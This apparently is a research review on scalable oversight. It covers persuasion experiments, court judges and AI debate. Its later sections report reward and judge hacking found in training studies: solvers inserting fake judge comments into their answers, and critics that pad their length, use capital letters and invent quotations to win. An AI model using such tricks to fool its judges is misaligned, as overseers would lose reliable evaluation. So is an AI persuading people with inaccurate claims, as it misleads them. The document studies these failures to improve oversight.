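Expertise in reasoning, as distinct from high test scores, may not make people harder to sway. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, who spend years analysing arguments, and to two comparison groups. The order has no bearing on what is right, but it changed people's answers by similar amounts in all three groups.

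After reading the dilemmas, the philosophers said whether they accepted related general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, on which it can be acceptable to cause harm as a side effect but not as a means. Their answers also depended substantially on which dilemma they had read first. This suggests that some of them adjusted their principles to fit a judgement that the order had influenced.

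Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, repeated the test with a problem about a disease and with the trolley problem, in which one can save several people from a runaway trolley by letting one person die. In the usual version of the disease problem, 600 people are at risk, and a programme that will save 200 of them sounds better than one under which 400 will die, although the two are the same.

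The order and wording of cases swayed philosophers as much as other academics. Making people wait before answering and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not help. *Philosophy professors fail on basic philosophy problems*, a forum post, quotes the researchers as saying that 94% of the philosophers had PhDs and that they found no level of expertise that reduced the effects of order or wording. Other researchers have since confirmed the findings, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, a website about the philosophy profession.

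These experiments tested expertise, not intelligence, since the comparison group had similar levels of education. They also used dilemmas with no agreed answer. People may have weaker convictions about these than about facts, so small cues can change their answers. An expert who can check whether a proof is correct has a firmer basis for judgment.

Debate can correct for order effects without better judges. Half of the judges can read the two sides in the opposite order, and the effects should roughly cancel. The effects of wording are harder to correct because each debater chooses their own words. The opponent can restate the case, pointing out that saving 200 people means letting 400 die, but asking philosophers to consider other descriptions didn't help, which suggests that this might not be enough.

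### AI persuaders against human experts

Psychologists wrote most of these messages themselves or took them from the news, but an AI can answer each person's objections as they come up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

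Hackenburg and colleagues varied the skill of the persuaders far more than most earlier studies. They held a tournament among 1,154 online participants and invited about the top tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations at work. Most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

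| Persuaders | Number | Change in attitude compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online participants | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

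The AI's lead over the coached debaters was measured within one experiment, while the other rows pool three experiments. AI models from four companies moved attitudes by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders. None of the 318 individual estimates for human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

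The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their 1.0-point improvement could be due to chance. Exceptional people with weeks of preparation did about twice as well as randomly chosen people, but still did worse than the AI.

In a fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3p, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6p.

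The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the average number of such claims predicted most of the differences in persuasion.

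The accuracy of the claims mattered much less. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard more inaccurate claims were barely more likely to feel that the other person had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Someone who spent all 14 minutes checking the 37 claims would have had about 23 seconds for each, and even a faster thinker would have had to look most of them up.

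Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In that last case, the message can persuade people who don't fully understand it, which McGuire's two steps don't allow for. A judge too busy to follow an argument would then be more vulnerable to it.

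These experiments are not direct evidence that the AI misled people, because they measured opinions on policy, and someone who changes their mind after hearing good arguments hasn't made a mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories, and others in which they talked people into them. But if people are as open to false claims as to true ones, they depend on the persuader to be honest.

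A lone persuader is also more like a consultant than a debater, because a debater faces an opponent and usually a word limit. The experiments by Carro and Khan and their colleagues used limits of 100 or 150 words per turn, which are looser than the limit that removed the AI's advantage but much tighter than the AI's usual 294 words. Limiting how much an AI may write could protect against misleading arguments more than choosing a somewhat cleverer judge would.

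### Which people the AI persuaded

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI's lead over human persuaders varied with 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded. Only two made a clear difference. These were the person's prior opinion, since people who already agreed had less room to move, and how much they already knew about the issue. The AI's lead was 7.0 points for less knowledgeable people (the 25th percentile) and 5.4 points for more knowledgeable ones (the 75th percentile).

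Knowledge of the issue cut the AI's persuasive lead over humans by less than a quarter. Because this comparison only measures that lead, it doesn't show how much knowledge protected people from persuasion in general. Knowing about an issue is also different from being intelligent.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is reassuring for public opinion but not for oversight, because a judge gives the verdict right after the argument, when the effect is strongest.

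The AI models in these conversations were instructed to persuade. Training on human approval could also lead models to do this without instructions. A 2024 experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues suggested as much, but it is disputed and used models that are now several generations old. The 2026 conversations are stronger evidence that current models can sway people, but they are less relevant to oversight in one respect, because they didn't have right and wrong answers as the earlier experiment did.

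### Beyond the tested range

Stanovich and colleagues studied mostly university students, who differ less in ability than the whole population, and this makes any link between ability and bias look weaker. If the true correlation were 0.30 and students varied 60% as much as the whole population, the correlation among students would be about 0.19. Stanovich and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that several of the correlations were zero, which a narrower range of ability wouldn't produce by itself.

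The headline studies and the AI conversations used adults recruited online, while most of the philosophers had doctorates and some were professors. None of these studies selected listeners for extreme reasoning ability, and none could include anyone above the present human range.

The figures for knowledge show that a trend within this range is weak evidence about people outside it. If knowledge follows a bell curve and the AI's lead shrinks in a straight line as knowledge rises, the lead would disappear about five standard deviations above the average, a level that roughly one person in ten million reaches. This estimate is unreliable because a small bend in the line would change it a lot, and nobody in the experiment was anywhere near that level.

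McGuire's model is another reason not to extrapolate linearly from existing studies. Ability could help against every argument psychologists have tried and then stop helping once arguments are so subtle that only very able people can follow them. And if intelligence mainly gives people more power to override a belief, as the explanation by Stanovich and colleagues suggests, a much more intelligent person would gain a lot in situations that warn them to do so, and perhaps nothing in situations that don't.

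In most of the psychological experiments, more and less intelligent people saw the same messages. Judge hacking tailors the arguments to the judge, so a more intelligent judge would face different arguments from the ones that fool other people. These experiments therefore can't measure how much of that judge's advantage would remain against tailored arguments.

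## Do expert judges decide adversarial court cases more accurately?

The evidence that expert judges decide adversarial court cases more accurately is weak, and weakest for the most technical cases. In adversarial courts, long used in Britain, the United States and many other countries, two sides with opposing interests present evidence and a judge or jury decides between them. The American judge Learned Hand pointed out that jurors need expert witnesses because they lack the experts' knowledge, but then have to choose between two experts who disagree. A judge who knew the subject might choose better.

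### Measuring accuracy without knowing the truth

Trials take place because people dispute the truth, so researchers rarely have a right answer to compare with the verdict. New evidence sometimes settles the matter later, but those cases are unusual and a poor guide to ordinary ones. A verdict can also be legally correct but factually wrong, as when a jury acquits a guilty person because the prosecution couldn't prove its case.

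Researchers therefore rely mostly on indirect measures.

| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury give verdicts on the same trial | How often at least one of them is wrong | It doesn't show which one |
| Appeals | How often a party thinks a decision is worth contesting | Parties also appeal because the stakes are high or an appeal is cheap |
| Reversals | How often a higher court disagrees | It covers only appealed cases, and the higher court may be wrong |
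| Invented cases with a known answer | Actual mistakes | Nothing depends on the decision, and the cases are short |

### When opponents make up for a naive judge

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows when a decision-maker, such as a judge, needs to be clever. It models people who try to influence a decision by supplying information that the decision-maker can verify. In the simplest case, the parties can hide evidence but can't fake it.

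Suppose a house owner sues a builder over ten defects, each of which costs £1,000 to repair. The builder caused six of them, so the right award is £6,000. Both sides have dated photographs that prove whether each defect was there before the building work. If neither side shows a photograph of a defect, a naive judge assumes a 50% chance that the builder caused it and awards £500. A sophisticated judge asks why a party who would have gained from showing the photograph didn't.

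| Who shows photographs | Naive judge awards | Sophisticated judge awards |
|---|---|---|
| Owner only | £8,000 | £6,000 |
| Builder only | £3,000 | £6,000 |
| Both | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Both, but the builder has lost two of his four useful ones | £7,000 | £6,000 |

The sophisticated judge doesn't need to hear from the owner's opponent. If only the owner shows photographs, the judge infers that the four missing ones would have hurt the owner's case. The naive judge gets the same result as long as both sides take part, because whichever party is hurt by the current estimate has a reason to correct it. Milgrom and Roberts's main conclusion is that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill.

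The last row shows what happens when one side has less evidence. The naive judge awards £1,000 too much. The sophisticated judge still awards the right amount, but only by knowing that the owner has all the photographs and would have shown the two in question if they helped. If the owner might have lost some too, even a sophisticated judge would have to guess.

Competition also fails if the parties share an interest in hiding something. For example, if the work had no planning permission and both sides would suffer from the court finding out, neither will mention it. Milgrom and Roberts find that in some settings competition and a sceptical decision-maker are enough only in combination.

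The example also assumes that the judge can understand the evidence. Anyone can look at a dated photograph, but if the dispute depended on an engineer's calculation of the load on a beam, a judge who couldn't follow it would have to rely on what each side said it proved. Expertise could matter a great deal here because it affects which evidence the judge can verify.

### Biased juries and one-sided evidence

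*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a civil trial with an even weaker decision-maker. Each side pays to produce statistical evidence and presents only part of it. The jury starts with a bias and wrongly treats the evidence it sees as a random sample. It still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

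Two selective presentations can add up to a fair one. As a simplified example, suppose a heater fails 30% of safety tests. A customer suing the manufacturer pays for 100 tests and shows the jury only the 30 failures. The manufacturer pays for 100 more and shows only the 70 passes. The jury sees 30 failures among 100 results and correctly concludes that the heater fails 30% of the time.

If the jury started with as much suspicion as ten earlier failures would have caused, it would in effect count 40 failures in 110 tests and estimate a failure rate of 36%. With 1,000 tests on each side, the same suspicion would raise the estimate only to 31%.

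The jury in this example gets the failure rate wrong when one side can pay for more tests. If the customer pays for 300 tests and the manufacturer for 100, the jury sees 90 failures and 70 passes and puts the failure rate at 56%, when the true rate is 30%. If the manufacturer produces no evidence, the jury sees only failures. A statistician on the jury would ask how many tests each side had run. Froeb and Kobayashi conclude that critics may overstate the harm done by jury bias and crude reasoning, but a jury that reasons crudely can't correct for unequal budgets.

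Their later paper, *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000), is less favourable to the adversarial system. It models an adversarial court as relying on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, and an inquisitorial court, where a neutral judge collects the evidence, as taking the average of a sample. Neither system is always better. If five honest estimates of a loss were £40,000, £45,000, £50,000, £55,000 and £110,000, a court that settled halfway between the two extremes would award £75,000, while the average is £60,000. The parties may know more than a neutral investigator, but an outlier has more influence when each side shows only its best evidence.

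### What silence tells the judge

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found that letting the two parties argue is strictly better than having the arbitrator investigate alone, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule for who loses if nobody proves anything.

To see why, suppose a supplier says it delivered some goods and the customer denies it. The goods arrived in 50 out of 100 such disputes. When they arrived, the supplier can prove it 80% of the time. When they didn't, the customer can prove it 40% of the time. Neither side has proof in the other 40 disputes, and the goods never arrived in 30 of those. An arbitrator who rules against the supplier whenever there is no proof therefore decides 90 of the 100 disputes correctly.

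An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds proof 60% of the time, whoever is right, is as well informed as the parties are on average. But this arbitrator learns nothing about who is right from failing to find proof. Out of 100 disputes, the arbitrator would find proof in 60 and guess correctly in half of the other 40, making 80 correct decisions.

In Shin's model, giving a party better information also has increasing returns, but giving the investigating arbitrator better information does not. This suggests improving the advocates before improving the arbitrator. However, the arbitrator needs to know which side is more likely to have proof. In this example, an arbitrator who put the burden of proof on the customer would decide only 70 disputes correctly, fewer than by investigating alone.

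The judge's task differs between the models, but they all depend on evidence that is hard or impossible to fake. If each side can easily distort the facts, the judge may hear two conflicting accounts and have no good way to choose between them.

### Judges and juries at the same trial

The oldest large comparison of professional and lay decision-makers is *The American Jury* (1966), in which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal jury trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison on 318 serious criminal trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC, asking each judge for a verdict before the jury announced its own. The table counts half of the hung-jury trials as acquittals and half as convictions.

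| Outcome | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judges and juries agreed in 78% of the trials in the 1950s and 75% in the later study. When they disagree about guilt, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree in 25% of trials, their error rates add up to at least 25%, so their average accuracy is at most 87.5%. Judges could be right every time and juries 75% of the time, or the other way round. If they were equally accurate and their mistakes were unrelated, each would be right about 85% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since they hear the same witnesses and a convincing liar could fool both.

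In most of the disagreements, the jury was more lenient than the judge. Farrell and Givelber's *Liberation Reconsidered* (2010) describes Kalven and Zeisel's explanation that a close case frees jurors from applying the law strictly and lets them act on other values. Eisenberg and colleagues found that juries mainly wanted stronger evidence before they would convict. Judges and jurors rated the evidence from 1 (weakest for the prosecution) to 7 (strongest). When judges rated it 4, about half of the juries convicted, but 65% of the judges would have. When they rated it 5, nearly 80% of juries convicted, compared with over 90% of judges. The gap remained after Eisenberg and colleagues controlled for the type of charge, location and jury make-up.

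Requiring more proof to convict is different from understanding the evidence less well. Someone who requires more proof will acquit more guilty people and convict fewer innocent ones.

If jurors had trouble following the evidence, they should disagree with the judge more often in complicated cases. This table shows how often judge and jury agreed, by how complex they rated the case.

| Complexity | Evidence, rated by judges | Evidence, rated by jurors | Law, rated by judges |
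|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 76% | 84% | 78% |
| Medium | 81% | 75% | 77% |
| High | 54% (13 trials) | 81% (16 trials) | 72% (29 trials) |

There is no clear trend. The drop to 54% might be real, but it comes from only 13 trials. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude, as Kalven and Zeisel did, that complexity explains little of the disagreement. That suggests legal training and years on the bench do little to help someone follow the evidence in an ordinary criminal trial. The sample had very few highly technical trials, so it is poor evidence about those.

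The comparison isn't quite fair to judges or juries. The judges' answers didn't decide the cases, so judges may have answered less carefully or more harshly than they would in a real decision. They also sometimes knew facts that the jurors didn't, although Kalven and Zeisel considered this a minor cause of disagreement.

### Teaching judges economics

Antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, is a harder test of a judge's understanding. Each side often hires an economist, and the judge has to choose between their statistical models. In a survey by the American Bar Association, only 24% of 42 antitrust economists thought judges usually understand the economic issues in a case.

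Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges*, collected 714 American antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006. They counted a case as complex if the written decision contained any of 14 terms, such as "regression" or "economic expert". They counted judges as trained if they had already attended a basic economics course of about two and a half weeks. They used appeals as their main sign of a mistake, reasoning that a party with its own economists can recognise a judge's error and has to pay to contest it.

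| Decisions | Number | Share appealed | Share of appeals that led to a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases | 222 | 50.5% | 27.7% |
| Simple cases | 492 | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| Trained judges | 97 | 22.7% | 13.6% |
| Untrained judges | 617 | 35.5% | 23.7% |

Trained judges look better on both measures, but the 13.6% reversal rate is based on only three reversals in 22 appeals. Part of the difference in appeals comes from the kinds of cases each group heard. The sample included 73 decisions by judges who work inside the Federal Trade Commission. None of these judges had taken the course, and parties appealed 92% of their decisions.

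Baye and Wright estimated that parties appealed complex cases about 11 percentage points more often than simple ones, after controlling for the year, the court, the type of case and who brought it. Training reduced appeals in simple cases by about 11 points, but this result was significant only at the 10% level. Without the agency's judges, the reduction was 9.5 points and equally uncertain.

In complex cases, trained judges showed no advantage. Baye and Wright suggest that basic economics is enough for simple cases but not for advanced statistical evidence. This is plausible, since the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner considers it unrealistic to expect an average judge or juror to understand every criticism of an econometric study, however skilfully an economist explains it. But the data can't rule out a benefit, because a reduction in appeals as large as the one in simple cases is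 well within the 95% range. The estimate for complex cases was an increase of about 9 points, with a range of roughly 15 points fewer to 32 points more.

The judges also chose whether to take the course. Those who did may have been more curious or careful to begin with, which would make the course look more useful than it was. Baye and Wright found that differences in political party didn't explain the result. Judges with a master's degree or doctorate were appealed about 6 percentage points less often, but this difference could be chance.

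Baye and Wright also found that judges' experience, measured by how many antitrust opinions they had written before, had almost no effect on appeals. They conclude that specialised courts, which would give judges repeated practice, are less likely to improve decisions than advanced training or court-appointed economists. This conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. Many of the judges had little or no antitrust experience, so the results tell us little about judges who would hear only antitrust cases for ten years.

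Whether parties appeal also depends on who will hear the appeal. Parties appealed only 17% of decisions in the region whose appeals court included Posner and Frank Easterbrook, both experts in antitrust. Trial judges there may have decided more carefully, or losing parties may have thought expert judges were unlikely to accept a weak appeal.

Patent cases raise similar problems, because the judge may have to understand a drug or a computer chip. Baye and Wright cite research showing that the specialised appeals court for patents overturned trial judges' interpretations of patents relatively often. This could mean that generalist judges do badly, or that the appeals court's own rulings were hard to predict. A 2001 study by Kimberly Moore found no difference in reversal rates between appeals judges with and without a technical background.

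### Cases with a known answer

With invented cases, researchers don't have to guess whether a verdict was right. Thompson and Schumann (1987) gave undergraduates written evidence that a suspect shared a characteristic with the criminal, told them how common the characteristic was, and compared their estimates of guilt with a correct calculation.

Suppose 2% of people have the blood type found at a crime scene, and the suspect has it too. If the other evidence gave a 10% chance of guilt, the match raises it to about 85%. A prosecutor might wrongly argue that there is only a 2% chance that the suspect is innocent, and a defence lawyer might wrongly argue that the match is worthless because 4,000 people in a city of 200,000 have this blood type.

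Presenting the match statistic as a conditional probability, such as the chance that an innocent person would match, led to more mistakes in favour of the prosecution, while presenting it as a percentage led to more in favour of the defence. When Thompson and Schumann showed students two fallacious arguments about such evidence, most missed the error in at least one of them and gave estimates in line with the bad reasoning. Hearing two lawyers doesn't help if both reason badly. In the blood-type example, the right answer lies somewhere between their arguments, but it isn't obvious where. A judge who knew how to do the calculation wouldn't need to rely on either lawyer.

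Professional judges can also be influenced by irrelevant figures. In 2001, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich reported on 167 American federal magistrate judges who answered questions about hypothetical cases. In one case, the judges set damages for a badly injured plaintiff, but some first had to rule on an obviously hopeless request to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000. They awarded about 29% less than the judges who hadn't seen that request. The judges were less prone than other people to some errors, such as being swayed by wording, but about equally prone to hindsight bias and to the influence of irrelevant figures.

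The same researchers later tested judges who handle only bankruptcy cases. Irrelevant numbers and the wording of a choice affected these specialists much as they had affected the generalists, and the researchers found no evidence that specialising improved judgement.

Knowing the rules for admitting evidence also doesn't make a judge good at assessing research. In 2000 the psychologists Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff asked judges in Florida whether they would let a jury hear an expert's study. Varying the study's quality, for example by leaving out the control group, had little effect on the judges' decisions.

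### How courts differ from AI debates

The two sides in court often differ in money and in the skill of their lawyers. In most debate experiments, both debaters are copies of the same model, which is closer to a court case where both sides can afford the same evidence. A naive judge should therefore do better in these experiments than in court, as long as the truth is no harder to argue for than the falsehood. Kalven and Zeisel thought that unequal lawyers were only a minor cause of disagreement between judges and juries. But a clever lawyer could mislead both the judge and the jury, and that mistake wouldn't show up as disagreement.

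Courts also restrict what the parties may present. A judge can keep unreliable testimony from the jury. Some debate protocols similarly certify that quotations are genuine, but they don't check for misleading inferences. A witness who lies under oath risks prison, whereas an AI debater that lies risks only losing the debate.

The most important difference between court cases and AI oversight is the capability gap. The only advantage lawyers and expert witnesses usually have over the judge is knowledge of one subject, as in the hidden-story experiments. Court cases are therefore a reasonable guide to how much subject knowledge helps a judge choose between rival experts, but a poor guide to judging an AI that reasons better than any of them. None of these studies measured the judges' general intelligence.

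A lawyer may appear before the same judge only a few dozen times and rarely learns exactly what changed the verdict. A developer could train an AI debater on thousands of verdicts from a model of a single judge, so judge hacking is a much greater risk in AI debate than in court.

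## Does improving the protocol help more than improving the judge?

Neither improvement consistently helps more than the other. When researchers hid a text from the judge, adding an opposing debater helped about as much as switching to a better judge. When they hid nothing, some judges gained a lot from an opponent and others gained nothing. The table compares the two gains, in percentage points of judge accuracy, for four experiments described earlier, each of which used several protocols and several judges.

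| Experiment | Better protocol, same judge | Better judge, same protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Consultancy to debate: +22 (GPT-4-Turbo), +10 (people) | GPT-4-Turbo to people: +24 in consultancy, +12 in debate |
| Kenton and colleagues | Consultancy to debate: a gain across all tasks | Gemma 7B to GPT-3.5, nothing hidden: debate goes from worse than direct answering to better |
| Elasky and colleagues | Consultancy to debate: +0.6 to +10.9 across eight pairings | Not measured, because the debaters changed along with the judge |
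| Carro and colleagues | Before to after debate: +16.3 (people), +5.5 (GPT-5.2), −1.5 (GPT-4o) | GPT-4o to GPT-5.2: −1.5 before the debate, +5.5 after it |

Only the experiment by Khan and colleagues has a clean figure in both columns. Together, the two improvements raised accuracy from 54% to 88%. That 34-point gain is less than the sum of their separate gains, 24 points for the better judge and 22 for the better protocol, but accuracy can't pass 100%, so odds are a fairer comparison. The better judge multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by about 3.0 and the better protocol by about 2.7. If each had the same effect on the odds with or without the other, the two together would give about 90% accuracy, close to the measured 88%.

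Carro and colleagues' figures are harder to interpret because their judges differed in what they already knew. GPT-5.2 was 33 points more accurate than people after the debates, but it had been 44 points more accurate before them. GPT-4o is a better comparison because it and GPT-5.2 were about equally accurate before the debates. Afterward GPT-5.2 was ahead by 5.5 points, which suggests that it made better use of the arguments, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

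### Why the figures only compare within a study

Within one study, the questions, debaters and scoring stay the same, so the two columns measure changes from a common starting point. All of these differ between studies. Khan and colleagues' consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Elasky and colleagues' consultant defended its own solution, which was usually right, so consultancy was harder to beat. Carro and colleagues compared each judge's answers with the same judge's earlier answers.

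Similar gains in accuracy can also remove different shares of judges' mistakes. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate raised human judges' accuracy by 10 points, from 78% to 88%, and removed nearly half of their mistakes. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, it raised accuracy by 10.9 points, from about 61% to 72%, and removed little more than a quarter of the mistakes.

Even within a study, the comparison depends on how much the researchers improved the protocol and the judge. Replacing GPT-4-Turbo with carefully selected people is one way to improve a judge, and another would have given a different number. None of these studies worked out what each improvement cost, so they can't show which one a developer should pay for first.

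Most of the gain from a better protocol comes from adding an opponent. Kenton and colleagues found that changing the number of turns, the number of candidate arguments the debaters chose from, or whether the judge saw worked examples made little difference. An opponent also helped when the AI could choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the AI had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Debate made the judge slightly less accurate than consultancy did when the AI had chosen correctly, and much more accurate when it hadn't. That is a good trade for a developer who wants to avoid rewarding confident mistakes.

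### Training against a better judge

All of these experiments measured verdicts on arguments from AIs that had not trained against the judge. A developer would train the AIs on the verdicts, which could lead to judge hacking. A better judge might then help less than the table suggests, or an opponent might help more.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) varied the judge and used no opponent, training two small models on school maths problems. The judge saw each problem and solution but had no answer key, and it did not learn during training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. The table shows the results for the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters.

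| Judge (all from the Qwen2.5 family) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy after 150 steps (33% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The best judge kept the model from getting worse but did not make it better. The same was true of the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, whose accuracy began at 61% and ended at 43%, 59% and 61% with the three judges. When Wang replaced the judge with an answer key, the larger model improved by 5.4 points. The smaller one showed no clear improvement even then, so the training method was also holding it back.

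Size alone did not make a judge hard to fool. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different model family, accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller model's wrong answers late in training.

Wang also tested whether judge hacking depends on the capability gap between judge and model, as the Elo model of oversight assumes, or on the judge itself. In one comparison, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over its model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had, so if only the gap mattered, it should have taken at least as long to fool. It was fooled after roughly 26 training steps, compared with 90 for the larger judge. This is evidence that the gap is not the only factor. But Wang had only 12 combinations of judge and model, too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, whereas a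 superhuman AI would be more capable than its judge.

Simple errors could fool the 7-billion-parameter judge. One problem asks how many pictures three people drew altogether. The model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer. An opponent would only have had to point out the mistake in the last sum.

A judge can also improve by reasoning before it decides. In an experiment from March 2026, a model trained against a judge that scored answers without reasoning showed severe reward hacking. Training against a much smaller judge that did reason gave better results. On a creative writing test, however, the model trained with the reasoning judge exploited it in a different way, getting its high scores by learning to write highly effective adversarial outputs.

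A judge that matches the AI is not enough either. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, looked at models trained on their own verdicts, with no reference answers, and concluded that the approach "fails structurally". A post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, written by the paper's own team, goes further. It hypothesises that strong training against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find flaws unless the developer adds something to prevent it. The team's evidence for "no matter how intelligent" is thin, because their main judge was a small model and the only other version they describe was a weakened one. Wang's results fit the idea that every judge has exploitable errors, but they also show that a better judge can halve the damage.

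### Training with an opponent

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the earliest of these training studies, again used the hidden-story questions and trained debaters against copies of themselves. It found a small but significant link between how well a model won debates and how much its transcripts helped the judge find the right answer. Training a lone consultant was less productive because the judge could not see how strong the other answer was, could not compare the two arguments side by side, and was easier to exploit with nobody to object.

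*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a larger test at Google DeepMind, on difficult maths problems where the judge had the same information as the debaters. The researchers trained a model about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read one solution and judged it. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a critique for the judge. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

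At its best point in training, the model that faced the judge alone solved 72.6% of new problems, compared with 74.7% for the model trained with a critic and 77.3% for one trained with an answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by not having the answers. That two-point gain is modest, and the researchers think what happened later in training is more important. Without a critic, the model's accuracy fell after its peak while the judge's approval kept rising, whereas accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic. Because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, keeping accuracy near its peak makes debate more useful than the two-point gain suggests.

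Without a critic, the solver learned to put fake judge comments in its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The same study comes close to measuring how much a better protocol can make up for a weaker judge. When the solver could reply to the critique, a model trained with the weakened judge described earlier, which could not reason step by step, solved nearly as many problems as one trained with the ordinary judge and a single critique, so the extra turn made up for most of what the judge had lost. However, the study handicapped only one judge, and a model that was weaker to begin with might respond differently.

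The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. The critic still used bold text and capital letters, and it invented quotations from the solution when the judge was the weakened one. This worries the researchers less than it might, because after training they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic. They compare a good critic to a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest case available whether or not the client is guilty.

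An experiment posted on a forum in 2026 gave less support for improving the judge. It used easier maths problems and two judges, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a copy of the debating model. With the smaller judge, debate produced better solvers than consultancy but worse ones than an answer key. With the stronger judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart, because that judge could classify nearly all the solutions correctly at the start.

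The critic in that experiment learned to harshly condemn every solution. When it had two turns, it agreed with the solver in the first and attacked the solution in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. As a result, both judges rejected more and more correct solutions, but the stronger judge's decline was slower and less severe. The solver kept improving anyway, probably because correct solutions were still more likely to be accepted than wrong ones. These figures come from a single training run per method, and the experimenters had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the debating model had nearly mastered the problems beforehand, which is probably why the experimenters had to restrict how long it could think.

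It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, the Google DeepMind researchers found that critics that did not learn gave results no better than the judge alone. The research group Arcadia Alignment found nearly the opposite. Instead of training, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that a weaker judge favoured. Without a critic, selecting solutions for the judge's approval made them less accurate on programming problems. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no further measurable improvement.

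The two results may differ because selecting from 50 solutions puts much less pressure on the solver than training does, which gives it thousands of steps to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment accepts that stronger pressure on the solver might make a stronger critic worthwhile. Its main results come from only 28 questions. Its method is also expensive. With replies to the critiques, the debaters' side alone costs about $500 per question.

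More rounds of debate don't always help. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, letting the solver reply raised accuracy on programming and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. On the proofs, giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

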